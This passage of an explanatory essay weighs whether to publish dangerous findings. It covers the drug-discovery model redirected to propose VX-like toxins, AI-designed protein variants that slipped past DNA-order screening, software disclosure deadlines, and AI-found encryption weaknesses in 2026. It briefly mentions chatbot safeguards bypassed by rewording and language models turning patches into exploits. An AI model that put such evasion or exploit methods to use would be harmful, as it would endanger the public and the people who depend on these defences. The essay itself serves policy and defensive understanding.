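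It also depends on what else an attacker needs. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle, in which the pieces that are hardest to find are the most dangerous to publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group must complete four steps, with a 50% chance of success at each of the first three and a 2% chance at the last. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.25%. A paper that guaranteed success at one of the easier steps would raise this to 0.5%, while one that guaranteed success at the last step would raise it to 12.5%, fifty times the original figure.

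The hard part in biology may well be manual skill, which scientific papers seldom convey. This is a good reason to think the four papers did less harm than their critics feared. But it also means a small improvement in teaching that skill could be more dangerous than a very detailed paper.

### When AI was the tool

AI has since produced dangerous results too. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small American company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's model proposed new drug molecules and normally penalised any it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead.

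In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the model had generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity than any of these. The researchers withheld the new molecules and the details of their approach, though the journal's reviewers could see the details.

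Ekins, the company's chief executive, co-wrote *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* and later described how it was published. The authors left out some details, and Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more details, and publication took five months. This process was more careful than the handling of the H5N1 research, but it began only after the model had produced the molecules. Ekins now asks whether the work should have happened at all.

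The redaction probably protected very little. The company's software resembled programs that anyone could download, and its training data came from a public database. The most useful thing an attacker could learn was that the method worked, and the authors could not warn people about the danger without revealing that. However, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment therefore showed only how easily someone could redirect such a model. A poisoner would still have to make the substance, and could already look up VX without the model.

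The second case concerns companies that make DNA to order. They use software to screen orders for sequences that resemble those of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. AI tools for designing proteins can propose a different sequence that might still do what the original protein does but get past the screening.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tried this on a computer with ricin, a plant poison, working with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker. When the team sent the potentially harmful sequences to four DNA companies, nearly all of the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025). When the team brought a paper on the work to a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, advised against distributing it.

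The researchers worked for the next two years to fix the problem. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they tested the screening software with four DNA companies and developed patches for it. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and thousands of these got past the software. After the patches, the software caught 97% of the variants that the team judged most dangerous, GlobalSpec reported. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) waited until after this work to publish the flaw in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

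Nobody knows whether the proteins in the remaining 3% would work, so that figure is not the chance that an attack would succeed. The team did not make any of them to find out. This followed the advice of *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, which warns against turning a gap in screening software into an actual biological hazard. The patches also do not affect orders placed with a company that does not screen.

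The team published its findings but withheld some of its data and code. It placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that vets each request. Access is tiered by risk, from low-risk summaries to the working software, and approved readers must sign an agreement on how they will use the material. This is close to the system that NSABB urged the US government to build in 2012, although a company and a non-profit set it up.

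It helped that the fix was a software patch that only a few firms had to install. No similarly small group could have protected the public against Fouchier's virus within two years.

### How far biology resembles AI

Biology resembles AI in two ways that computer security often does not. First, defences are slow to put in place, since a new vaccine or antitoxin can take years to develop and hospitals then have to stock it. Many misuses of AI, such as voice cloning, are similarly hard to fix. Second, many people can benefit from the research. Flu researchers in many countries could use the H5N1 results, and the model that generated nerve agents was built to find medicines, so secrecy hurts many people who have no bad intentions.

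The main difference between the biology papers and AI is that using a biology paper takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, while a working program for attacking computers, or a downloaded model that can write one, requires none of these. No known disaster followed the four biology papers, but that may be only because so few people could use them, so it is poor evidence that publishing a dangerous AI model would be safe.

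AI may also weaken this barrier within biology. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, models trained on biological data can increasingly predict how mutations affect a virus, which researchers previously had to learn from animal experiments. Such a model could supply one of the harder pieces of Lewis and colleagues' puzzle, and a chatbot that taught laboratory skills well could supply another. Releasing the weights of either would call for more caution than publishing a typical biology paper.

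AI developers have one advantage over Fouchier and Kawaoka because they can plan for the danger before the result exists. They can assess a model before training it, leave hazardous biology out of its training data, and decide in advance who will get access. Biologists are moving in the same direction. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, an August 2026 proposal, recommends that institutions and journals review risky papers before authors submit them, agree on criteria for redaction, and share the most dangerous data through secure platforms that record who uses them.

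## Why does computer security publish the flaws it finds?

People who find flaws in software mostly argue about when to publish them, rather than whether to, as biologists do when they find something dangerous. The usual practice in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, gives them a deadline, and then tells the public. This has worked fairly well because the software's maker (the "vendor") can often repair it quickly. But AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and in November 2026 both Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines.

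### Hobbs and the unpickable locks

The argument for publishing flaws is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to the Great Exhibition in London and picked the Chubb detector lock, which the English had trusted for decades, in 25 minutes. According to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, he then picked it again in seven minutes. He also opened a Bramah lock, which took 51 hours of work over sixteen days.

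Some people thought it wrong to discuss the weaknesses of locks in public. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any book could teach them. Only honest buyers were uninformed. They compared discussing these weaknesses to exposing how London milk was adulterated. Dairymen already knew every method, so exposing their tricks only taught customers to be careful. Hobbs and Dodd also argued that open discussion would encourage inventors to make better locks.

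In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the treatise assumed that attackers had high counterfactual possession and defenders had low, but nobody had measured either. Hobbs also had a commercial motive, since he represented an American firm that sold a rival lock. A defender of the Bramah lock pointed out that the one Hobbs opened was forty years old, with iron parts the makers had since replaced with steel. Neither English firm lost sales, according to the Linda Hall Library, but another American picked the lock that Hobbs's firm had exhibited, and Hobbs's firm went out of business.

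### From mailing lists to deadlines

In the early 1990s, people who found a software flaw usually reported it to the vendor or to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports on to vendors. Many of them complained that vendors did nothing. The Bugtraq mailing list, which began in 1993, and the Full Disclosure list, which followed in 2002, let them publish the details. This warned users and embarrassed vendors into acting. But attackers read the lists too, and could learn of a flaw on the same day as the vendor.

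For more than a decade, Google's security researchers reported flaws privately without a deadline and let each vendor decide when to go public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Project Zero, the company's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, therefore settled on a 90-day deadline.

From 2021, if a vendor released a fix by the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install it. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The deadline will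 fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's deadline is seven days. Hardware makers occasionally get longer. Project Zero allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

### From discovery to an installed update

Someone who finds a flaw first has to confirm that it is real and write a report that lets the vendor reproduce it. The vendor checks the report, decides how serious the flaw is, and writes and tests a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The vendor then releases the patch with a public notice, usually under a number from CVE, a shared catalogue of known flaws. Users are safe from the flaw only once they install the patch.

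A patch often has to pass through another company before it reaches users. A chip maker may write a patch for its driver, but phone manufacturers have to add it to their own software before phone owners can install it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, the team began in July 2025 to announce each report within about a week, naming the vendor and the product but giving no technical details. Manufacturers then know that a patch may be coming. Willis doesn't expect this to help attackers, which is plausible because everyone already knows that complex software has flaws, whereas hardly anyone knew in early 1945 that a nuclear bomb would work.

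Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the list of these announcements, shows how much repair times vary. In 2026 the developers of FreeType, a free library for displaying fonts, fixed all of its listed flaws within four days. The Linux kernel's developers took 7 to 31 days, and the makers of PowerVR graphics drivers took 84 to 101. Project Zero does not know when most of the fixes first reached a user's device. On 3 November, six flaws were still not fixed after the deadline. Five of them were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and the oldest had gone unfixed for more than seven months.

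### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

By July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. One vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Since February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a two-week grace period, which the team offered to vendors that had nearly finished a fix. The number of fixes in those two weeks suggests that vendors were working to the deadline.

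These are Project Zero's own figures, and without a comparison group they can't separate the effect of the deadline from other improvements in software security. However, in an independent study published in *Information Systems Research* in 2010, Ashish Arora and three co-authors reported that once a flaw became public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times.

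Publishing a flaw to get it patched faster is worth the risk only if attackers might have found it anyway. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private stockpile of about 200 unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that between 15% and 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

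The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public, so they would have missed any flaw that two governments were both keeping secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in popular programs, where many researchers look for the same kinds of flaw. The difference matters for deadlines. At 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 90 days is only about 1.4%, and a vendor could safely take longer, but at the Android rate the chance is one in five.

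### When nobody can send a patch

Coordinated disclosure works only if someone can fix the flaw and the finder knows who that is. The fix has to take little work, remove the flaw completely, and reach users quickly. Other people also have to be likely to find the flaw, since otherwise keeping it secret would be safer. Shevlane and Dafoe think they usually are, because programmers keep producing new flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

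Software does not always meet these conditions. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, normally gave vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In 2022, after paying for the same bugs more than once, it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that an earlier patch had failed to remove, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

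Disclosure deadlines are a much worse fit for mechanical locks. Matt Blaze of AT&T Labs quietly told locksmiths and the police about a master-key weakness in autumn 2002, then published it in 2003. A deadline would have achieved nothing because no single company could repair the locks. Blaze explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that he went public because the details seemed to be spreading among criminals.

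After the *New York Times* reported the discovery, locksmiths sent Blaze angry letters. Most said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze 2003) calls these complaints self-cancelling, but they can both be true. If "everyone" meant locksmiths and experienced burglars, publication could still teach the method to a tenant with a grudge. Such a tenant could use the method but not invent it, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

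Blaze's better argument was that the trade's silence gave buyers no reason to choose safer locks. Designs that resisted the method already existed, but he had heard that locksmiths had known of the weakness for more than fifty years without warning their customers. One defence of the silence was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face, which Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, described as the prevailing opinion in physical security.

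Publication could therefore improve the next generation of locks, but it did little for buildings that already had the old ones. Their owners had to pay for replacements, while anyone who wanted to misuse the method could start at once. Fifty years of secrecy had made this worse, because people kept installing vulnerable locks.

### What AI has changed

AI models find flaws in large numbers. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to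 30 Days by 2028*.

AI models are finding software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic uses its Claude models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. The table combines the May counts in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) with newer counts from Anthropic (2026).

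| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of the unpatched reports are recent, and others may be mistaken or describe flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. Still, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Possible flaws also wait for review before they reach maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them by November, and confirmed 94% of those.

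ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one, which took 31. Both could be right, because Project Zero's public list for the year contains only about a hundred flaws, and a project that can fix one well-documented flaw in a month may not be able to fix fifty.

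Attackers have become faster too. A patch shows which lines of code the vendor changed, and a skilled person can work backwards from them to an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand did this in half an hour with a language model, using patches for React, a popular tool for building websites. Anand also reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks.

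Even a very short period of secrecy can now fail. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, other people independently found and published the same kind of flaw, before any distributor had a patch. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using it. Anand chose these striking cases to make a point, so they don't show how quickly attackers usually act. But based on what it has seen, Project Zero assumes, as a rough model, that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack.

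AI also weakens Project Zero's old defence of publishing unfixed flaws. The team argued that this hardly helped attackers, because a report usually covered only one of several flaws needed for a real attack. In its view, anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could have found a different flaw without the report. A model that can supply the rest makes such a report useful to many more people.

### Shorter deadlines or longer ones?

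Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports it sends on 1 January 2027. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the company's reason is that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but has not given a rate.

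The Android figure allows a rough estimate of what a shorter deadline can achieve. If somebody else has a 20% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, and AI makes discovery *k* times faster, the chance after *t* days is 1 − 0.8^(*kt*/90). Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is five. The chance over 90 days rises to 67%, and a 30-day deadline reduces it to 31%, still above the original 20%. But this assumes that the vendor finishes the patch within 30 days. If it doesn't, publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker at once.

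Vendors raised this danger when Project Zero consulted them. They also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that companies with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by introducing the 30-day deadline in stages. Anthropic relies more on exceptions. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it allows an extra 14 days if a vendor is making progress, and promises not to send a project large batches of reports without first trying to agree on a pace. It will also negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws in the rules of an internet protocol.

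The two also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. That is a good reason if vendors can fix every flaw. When they can't, Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws at least encourages them to fix those first.

Anthropic and Project Zero also differ on what to do after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give people time to install the patch. Project Zero thinks this gives users a false sense of secrecy, since attackers can study the patch immediately. The delay probably still hinders the least capable attackers, but it also keeps details from defenders who are deciding which of many updates to install first.

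OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by contrast, sets no deadline by default, because OpenAI expects AI to find more complex flaws that take longer to repair. This is easier on maintainers, but Google's researchers had spent a decade letting vendors set the pace and were disappointed with the results.

None of these policies makes users install a patch once it exists. American officials have considered cutting federal agencies' deadline for installing patches from two weeks to three days, according to Information Security Buzz. An expert quoted in the same article thinks three days is too short for organisations that still update their systems by hand. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching, and for more investment in automated repair. Better repair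 tools would be useful under any deadline.

### Does the same rule work for AI models?

Coordinated disclosure works fairly well for flaws in a model's safeguards. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain wording gets a company's chatbot to give instructions it should withhold. The researcher knows whom to tell, and the company can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. Other users may well find the same wording, so keeping quiet would not protect anyone for long. However, the fix is often incomplete, because a slightly different wording may still work. It also does not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

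A harmful ability is a different problem from a security flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that if a model causes harm by accident, for example by producing racist text nobody asked for, its developer can delay release and fix the model. When someone misuses a model deliberately, the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. As with cloned voices, the defence then has to come from changes outside the model, which no vendor can make by issuing a patch.

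The waiting period used for software flaws was also no guide to how long OpenAI should withhold GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who built and released their own version of the model in 2019, criticised OpenAI for holding back the original for several months when researchers who find software flaws often wait only about one month before publishing them. That month gives the vendor time to write a patch, but nobody was writing a patch that would protect readers from fake text.

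The main exception is a model that finds software flaws, which its developer could give to defenders first and release once they had made their repairs. But between May and November 2026, maintainers patched only about three of the flaws Anthropic had reported each day. At that rate, the 4,458 still unpatched in November would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Maintainers would not need to fix all of them before a release, and automated repair could speed up the work. Still, open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so attackers might have a similar model long before maintainers had finished.

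## Who should know about a mathematical result that weakens encryption?

A mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every program and device that uses the method. A software patch repairs only one program, and replacing everything affected can take years. Academic cryptographers still publish most of the weaknesses they find, because people trust a method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. Intelligence agencies tend to keep theirs secret so they can go on reading other people's messages. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took a position between the two by announcing their findings but withholding the details.

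### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

Governments did nearly all serious research on codes until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they can use to decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now known as RSA.

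A small example shows why RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard. The owner of a key picks two primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 7. To encrypt the message 2, a sender calculates 2^7 = 128 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 18. The owner decrypts it by raising 18 to the power of a private number, 23, and dividing by 55, which leaves the original 2. The private number works because 7 × 23 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, so anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can work it out. Real keys use primes about 300 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to recover them from their product.

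In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work might break the arms export rules, which covered cryptography. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and a Senate committee later concluded that the agency had not told him to write. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers considered the question. At the conference, Hellman presented two students' work for them, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers.

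In April 1978 the agency did use the law. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency asks. The office sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

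The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some cryptographers sent papers, and the agency seldom objected. Many others never took part, and the scheme gradually fell out of use.

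Breit's similar scheme had worked in 1940, when most of the physicists feared a common enemy. The cryptographers mostly thought they were protecting people, since banks and businesses needed good encryption. The agency asking them to hold back had an interest in weak encryption.

### What the agencies already knew

British officials had secretly discovered public-key encryption first. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea by 1970, and Clifford Cocks worked out essentially RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept its part in the discovery secret until 1997, but outsiders had the same mathematics within about four years of Cocks's work, and GCHQ had made little use of its lead.

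Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by comparing what it does to pairs of similar messages, stayed secret for longer. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 while designing DES, which became the US government's standard cipher. The NSA already knew the technique, and IBM agreed to keep it quiet but made DES resistant to it. Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered and published it around 1990. Until then, users of DES had protection that nobody had explained to them, but other designers did not know what to defend against. Some, such as the makers of the Japanese cipher FEAL, published ciphers that the technique could break.

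A random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG did more than anything else to make cryptographers distrust the NSA. Encryption programs make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. This generator used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which points can be added together. At each step it took a secret number *r*, output most of the point *rQ*, and used *rP* to set its next state. Anyone who had chosen the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, could multiply the output point by *d* to get *rP* and then predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Everyone else would have to find *d* from *P* and *Q*, and elliptic-curve encryption relies on that problem being hard.

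Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan news site, recounts what followed. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had created the generator and pushed it into a government encryption standard written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a popular product. RSA denied trying to weaken its products, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

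Some of the distrust that followed was probably misplaced. The NSA had also supplied unexplained "seed" numbers for NIST's elliptic curves, and people suspected a trick for two decades. In October 2026 Anthropic traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote that this ruled out the best-known way of hiding a weakness in the curves, although one of the selection rules is still unexplained. The agency could have avoided the suspicion by explaining its apparently innocent choice of seeds.

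### HAWK and the lattice papers

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments have been preparing to replace them with post-quantum methods. One of these, a digital signature method called HAWK, was a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the attacker's work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

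Anthropic could publish the attack safely because nobody outside research was using HAWK, as Metz points out in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought AI had become good at breaking codes at the best possible time, since the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods (comment reposted by Willison, 29 July 2026).

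Anthropic's next results concerned methods already in use. Most post-quantum standards rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller but might help an attacker.

In November Anthropic privately showed its lattice findings to several cryptographers and to the US government, and on 30 November it published four papers. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that, for very large keys, solves some of the problems behind these standards faster than any earlier method. For keys of the size people use, it is much slower than existing attacks. Reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the algorithm would need a quantum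 computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and the observable universe does not contain enough atoms to build one.

A new attack can be faster than an old one in theory but useless in practice, because their running times grow at different rates as keys get longer. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). These formulas are invented, but the new one is "quasi-polynomial", like the growth of Anthropic's algorithm. At *n* = 512, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one 2^729, so nobody would use the new one. At *n* = 65,536, the old attack takes 2^16,384 steps and the new one only 2^4,096. A theoretical result can still reduce confidence in the encryption because an improvement to the new attack could lower the key size at which it becomes faster, bringing it closer to the sizes used in practice.

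Anthropic said its results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but raised it in unstructured ones. A newly formed panel of more than 20 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment the same evening. It advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer would break the older methods far more easily. It also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had made. Publishing failed attacks is not dangerous, and it would help defenders judge which methods to trust.

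### How the secret half-leaked

By then, rumours of a much worse result had been circulating for almost a week. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, commented on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that the AI labs were withholding "one or more bombshells" in cryptography, but that he was much less sure what they were and that the details might have been garbled in retelling.

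On 27 November he said he had specific information that the labs would soon publish an important theoretical result that posed no imminent danger, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). He had also heard rumours of other findings that would be dangerous if true, but had no solid information about them. The lattice papers fitted the first description, and the companies' later announcement partly fitted the second, although they denied any immediate danger.

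Most readers did not make this distinction. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reported that the technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and structured lattices. Elon Musk then repeated a rumour that a leading lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which protects much online banking. Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

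The title of Anthropic's main lattice paper leaked through a hash, a method that Partnership on AI recommends for proving priority. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had received a briefing on the paper and posted a hash of its title. Someone had worked out the title from the hash by 7:10 the next morning, according to a timeline on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. A good hash function can't be run backwards, but anyone can hash guesses until one matches. This can work for a title, which is short and follows the conventions of its field, but not for a whole paper, which has far too many possible wordings. Hoskinson could have prevented the leak by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the title before hashing it.

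*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the review group tried to calm people by launching a website that listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement, but readers took it as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel thinks commentators should have waited for the group to finish its work. The mathematician Elliot Glazer instead blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the lattice result secret for weeks, since it turned out to be harmless. But the reviewers needed some time to establish that.

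The worst market reaction followed a false claim. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problem that quantum computers can, including breaking RSA. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by as much as 22% that day before OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied the claim. Denials are a limited remedy, because if a company denies every false rumour, people can infer that a rumour is true when the company declines to comment.

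### What is public about the December findings

On 2 December the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. That wording does not rule out an attack too expensive to use against more than a few targets.

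Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in their own joint statement that these discoveries were theirs and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which methods are weaker? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How much weaker? | Not public |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Not public |
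| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not public; each worked separately |
| When did they find it? | "In recent months"; they withhold the exact dates |
| Who knows the details? | The US government and an undisclosed number of people with restricted access |

On 2 December the investor Nic Carter suggested two explanations for the NSA's urgency, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to break RSA or elliptic curves, or the agency was worried about the lattice result. The companies have since ruled out the second explanation. They also say that the post-quantum standards are safe because they use different mathematics, which suggests that the weakness is in the mathematical problems behind RSA, elliptic curves or both. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare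 told people to assume that both are affected. This doesn't mean anyone can break them now. A method that cut the work of breaking RSA a millionfold would be a remarkable discovery, but the attack could still require far too much computation to be practical.

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also told the *Financial Times* that there had been a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His centre is part of GCHQ, so this second opinion also comes from an agency that breaks codes.

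### The request to pause

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began, and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. None of these accounts mentions a legal order.

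*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the discussions had gone on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote on 5 December that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which the news agency AFP took as a sign that the tests continue.

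Pausing research is a much stronger measure than withholding a result, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, opposes it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing results that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time. But she argues that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and would leave defenders knowing less about which methods to trust.

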